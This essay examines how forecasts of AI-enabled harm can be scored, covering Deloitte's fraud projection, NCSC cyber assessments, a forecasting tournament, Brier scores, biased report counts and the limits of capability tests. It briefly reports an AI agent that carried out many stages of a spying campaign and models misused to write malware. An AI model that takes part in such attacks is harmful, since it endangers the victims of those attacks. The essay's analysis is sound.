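In 2024 Deloitte put American fraud losses for the previous year at $12.3 billion and predicted that generative AI could "enable" a rise to $40 billion by 2027. Its researchers scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's complaint centre tracks for exposure to generative AI. They then assumed a growth rate for each type in a conservative, a base and an aggressive scenario, basing the rates on past trends and the judgment of Deloitte's fraud specialists.

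The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion in losses that the FBI recorded for all online crime in 2023, two years before it published any figures on AI. The starting figure therefore doesn't measure AI fraud, and the $40 billion is a forecast of all reported losses when criminals have generative AI.

Several later articles did not make this distinction. CryptoPolitan's *Deloitte projects $40 billion losses in AI-led fraud by 2027* described the whole amount as generative-AI fraud and compared it with "the $12.3 billion recorded in 2023". The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, also wrote that fraud from generative AI would rise from $12.3 billion. Quartz was more careful and described fraud losses in general, though it limited them to banking. Deloitte's wording made the mistake easy, because "enable" can suggest that all of the fraud involves AI. A few months later, Deloitte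 (2024) wrote more clearly that AI could "drive a substantial increase" in losses.

Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year implies losses of about $21.4 billion in 2025. (Reaching its forecast of $40 billion would actually take 34% a year.) The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, so the forecast has been almost exactly right so far if it meant all losses. If it meant only AI fraud, it was about 24 times too high, since complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million.

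Even the accurate reading is poor evidence that AI is driving the growth. The FBI's total rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44% a year. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Anyone who expected fraud to keep growing, but somewhat more slowly, could have made the same forecast without considering AI.

Email fraud is a better test of Deloitte's reasoning, because Deloitte singled out business email compromise as especially vulnerable to generative AI. Losses from it rose from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3 billion in 2025, while total losses roughly doubled. Deloitte's aggressive scenario put AI email fraud at $11.5 billion by 2027. If that is an annual figure, email fraud losses would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach it, even if AI were behind all of them. Total losses are on course to match Deloitte's forecast, but mostly because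 of investment fraud rather than the email fraud Deloitte used to explain it.

The Daily Hodl gives $30 billion as Deloitte's base case, which would make $40 billion the aggressive case. The 2025 figure falls between the paths for the two cases. Deloitte attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so nobody can score the forecast properly even in 2027.

### British cyber assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses fixed terms to express how probable its predictions are. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "unlikely" 25–35%. In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

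No count of attacks can show whether AI increased the volume and impact of cyber attacks, as the NCSC forecast. If attacks rose by 10%, they might have risen by 15% without AI, which also helps defenders, and if they fell by 10%, they might have fallen by 20% without it. When the NCSC later announced a speech by its chief, it said that criminals use AI "to increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" (NCSC). This repeats the forecast almost word for word in the present tense, with no measurement to support it.

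The NCSC's more detailed judgments are easier to compare with evidence. It expected AI to help novices most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people, and to give attackers of every kind little or no help in moving between computers inside a victim's network. Only 6.5% of the accounts that Anthropic banned for misusing Claude used it to move between computers in this way, which is consistent with the forecast. But 69% used it to develop tools, mostly malware, where the NCSC expected small or moderate gains for most attackers. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because people can use AI constantly for a task and gain little from it.

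In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. Six months later, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which an AI agent carried out many stages of the attack by itself. That came close to what the NCSC had called unlikely, but the attack was not fully automated. Even a fully automated attack would not prove the judgment wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Judging the agency's forecasts fairly would take dozens of predictions with clear outcomes.

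Two of its other statements are almost impossible to prove wrong. The 2024 assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", so any large error could be blamed on that assumption. The 2025 assessment added that "technical surprise is likely", which is sensible advice, but nobody could say what would count as no surprise.

### Forecasts with a score

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament designed so that forecasts could be scored. In it, 169 subject experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated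 it more (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

The Brier score is a common way to score probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 25%, they score 0.0025 and 0.0625 if it doesn't happen, and 0.9025 and 0.5625 if it does.

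| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who gave 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| Forecaster who gave 25% | 0.56 | 0.0625 |

When two forecasts of a rare harm differ, the lower one usually scores slightly better, but it scores much worse if the harm happens. It takes many questions to tell which forecaster is better, and there are very few about rare harms.

The institute has since set up a panel to forecast AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. A probability with a date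 is easier to check than a general warning, but someone still has to decide how much help counts as substantial.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI capability, but that doesn't mean they underestimated harm, which also depends on how defences and habits change. Nobody knows how well accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy on catastrophes. The institute hopes that questions due in 2030 will help, but they may not help much. When researchers looked for questions that would bring sceptics and worried forecasters closer together on AI catastrophe, they expected one of the best to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

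### When the answer comes from a biased count

Somebody also has to decide what happened before a forecast can be scored. If that decision depends on a biased count, people who predict the bias will score better.

Suppose that in January 2025 a forecasting site had asked whether the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children would receive more than a million reports connected with generative AI that year. The answer would have been yes, but only because of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, almost all of them false alarms. A forecaster who understood the abuse perfectly and expected about 400,000 reports would have scored much worse than one who guessed that a large company was about to change its scanning.

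The source used to check a forecast can matter as much as the forecast itself. Suppose the question is whether AI-enabled fraud cost Americans more than $5 billion in 2025. Losses under the FBI's AI label were $893 million, so by that measure the answer is clearly no. Gallup's survey suggests losses of about $8 billion, with a range of roughly $3 billion to $17 billion, so by that measure the answer is probably yes. Averaging more forecasters doesn't help, because they are all trying to predict the same faulty number. It would be better to name the source and its definition in the question, and to ask the same question about a second source with different errors.

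### What quiet years can show

Bias in the counts is less of a problem for the rarest and worst harms, because a disaster that killed a million people would be recorded. But these harms are so rare that there are usually none to count.

If a disaster has the same chance p of happening every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the quiet years, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

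p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly chance still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The 53% figure is an upper limit on the yearly chance, not an estimate of it. Four years without an event are also consistent with no risk at all. Many of the higher values below that limit are implausible on common-sense grounds, but the four-year record alone can't rule them out. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% would take almost 300 years without an event.

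Years without a catastrophe give some support to the lower of two forecasts. In the Delphi study, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Suppose a sceptic says 1%, and an observer thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right. If 2030 comes without a catastrophe, that outcome had a 99% chance if the sceptic was right and a 78.5% chance if the experts were. The observer should then give the sceptic about a 56% chance of being right, up from 50%.

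The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1%, then 2%, 4% and 8%, there would still be an 86% chance of four years without one, and if the doubling continued, the chance in the fifth year would be 16%. The absence of a harm is also weaker evidence when there were few opportunities for it. Almost eight years have passed since the London workshop without a known terrorist attack by driverless car, but for most of that time there were hardly any such cars to use.

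### Tests of what AI can do

Capability tests, in which researchers check whether an AI system can perform a dangerous task, can give warning before anyone is hurt. They are most useful when lack of skill holds attackers back. In January 2024 the NCSC expected the search for new software flaws to keep depending on human experts. If a test shows that a model can do that work, as Anthropic's Mythos can, defenders learn about it, possibly before any break-ins result. Forecasts can also give such early warning, unlike databases, complaints and surveys, but both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

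Tests are also useful for harm that AI systems do themselves, because that harm doesn't depend on an attacker choosing to act. When OpenAI tests how its chatbot replies to a suicidal user, it measures the failure directly, though only in conversations it chose. For both attacks and harm by the system itself, a reassuring result deserves less trust than a worrying one, because a model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions or extra tools.

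Capability tests don't measure whether anyone will choose to use an ability. Criminals usually want the cheapest method that works. Voice cloning was already good enough to fool a parent when the FBI first published figures on AI-related crime, yet most of the reported losses came from investment scams. Other harms need so little skill that tests of advanced abilities would miss them. A teenager can make a fake nude of a classmate with simple software, and a better model might not make any difference.

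Ridout told Rogelberg that AI video had been good enough for a couple of years before political campaigns started using it, because they were cautious about the ethics and about how their own voters would react. Both parties could buy the same software, but Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88% of the spending on AI ads up to 11 October. Testing that software in 2024 could have shown that the Talarico ad was possible, but not that one party would embrace such ads two years later while the other mostly held back.
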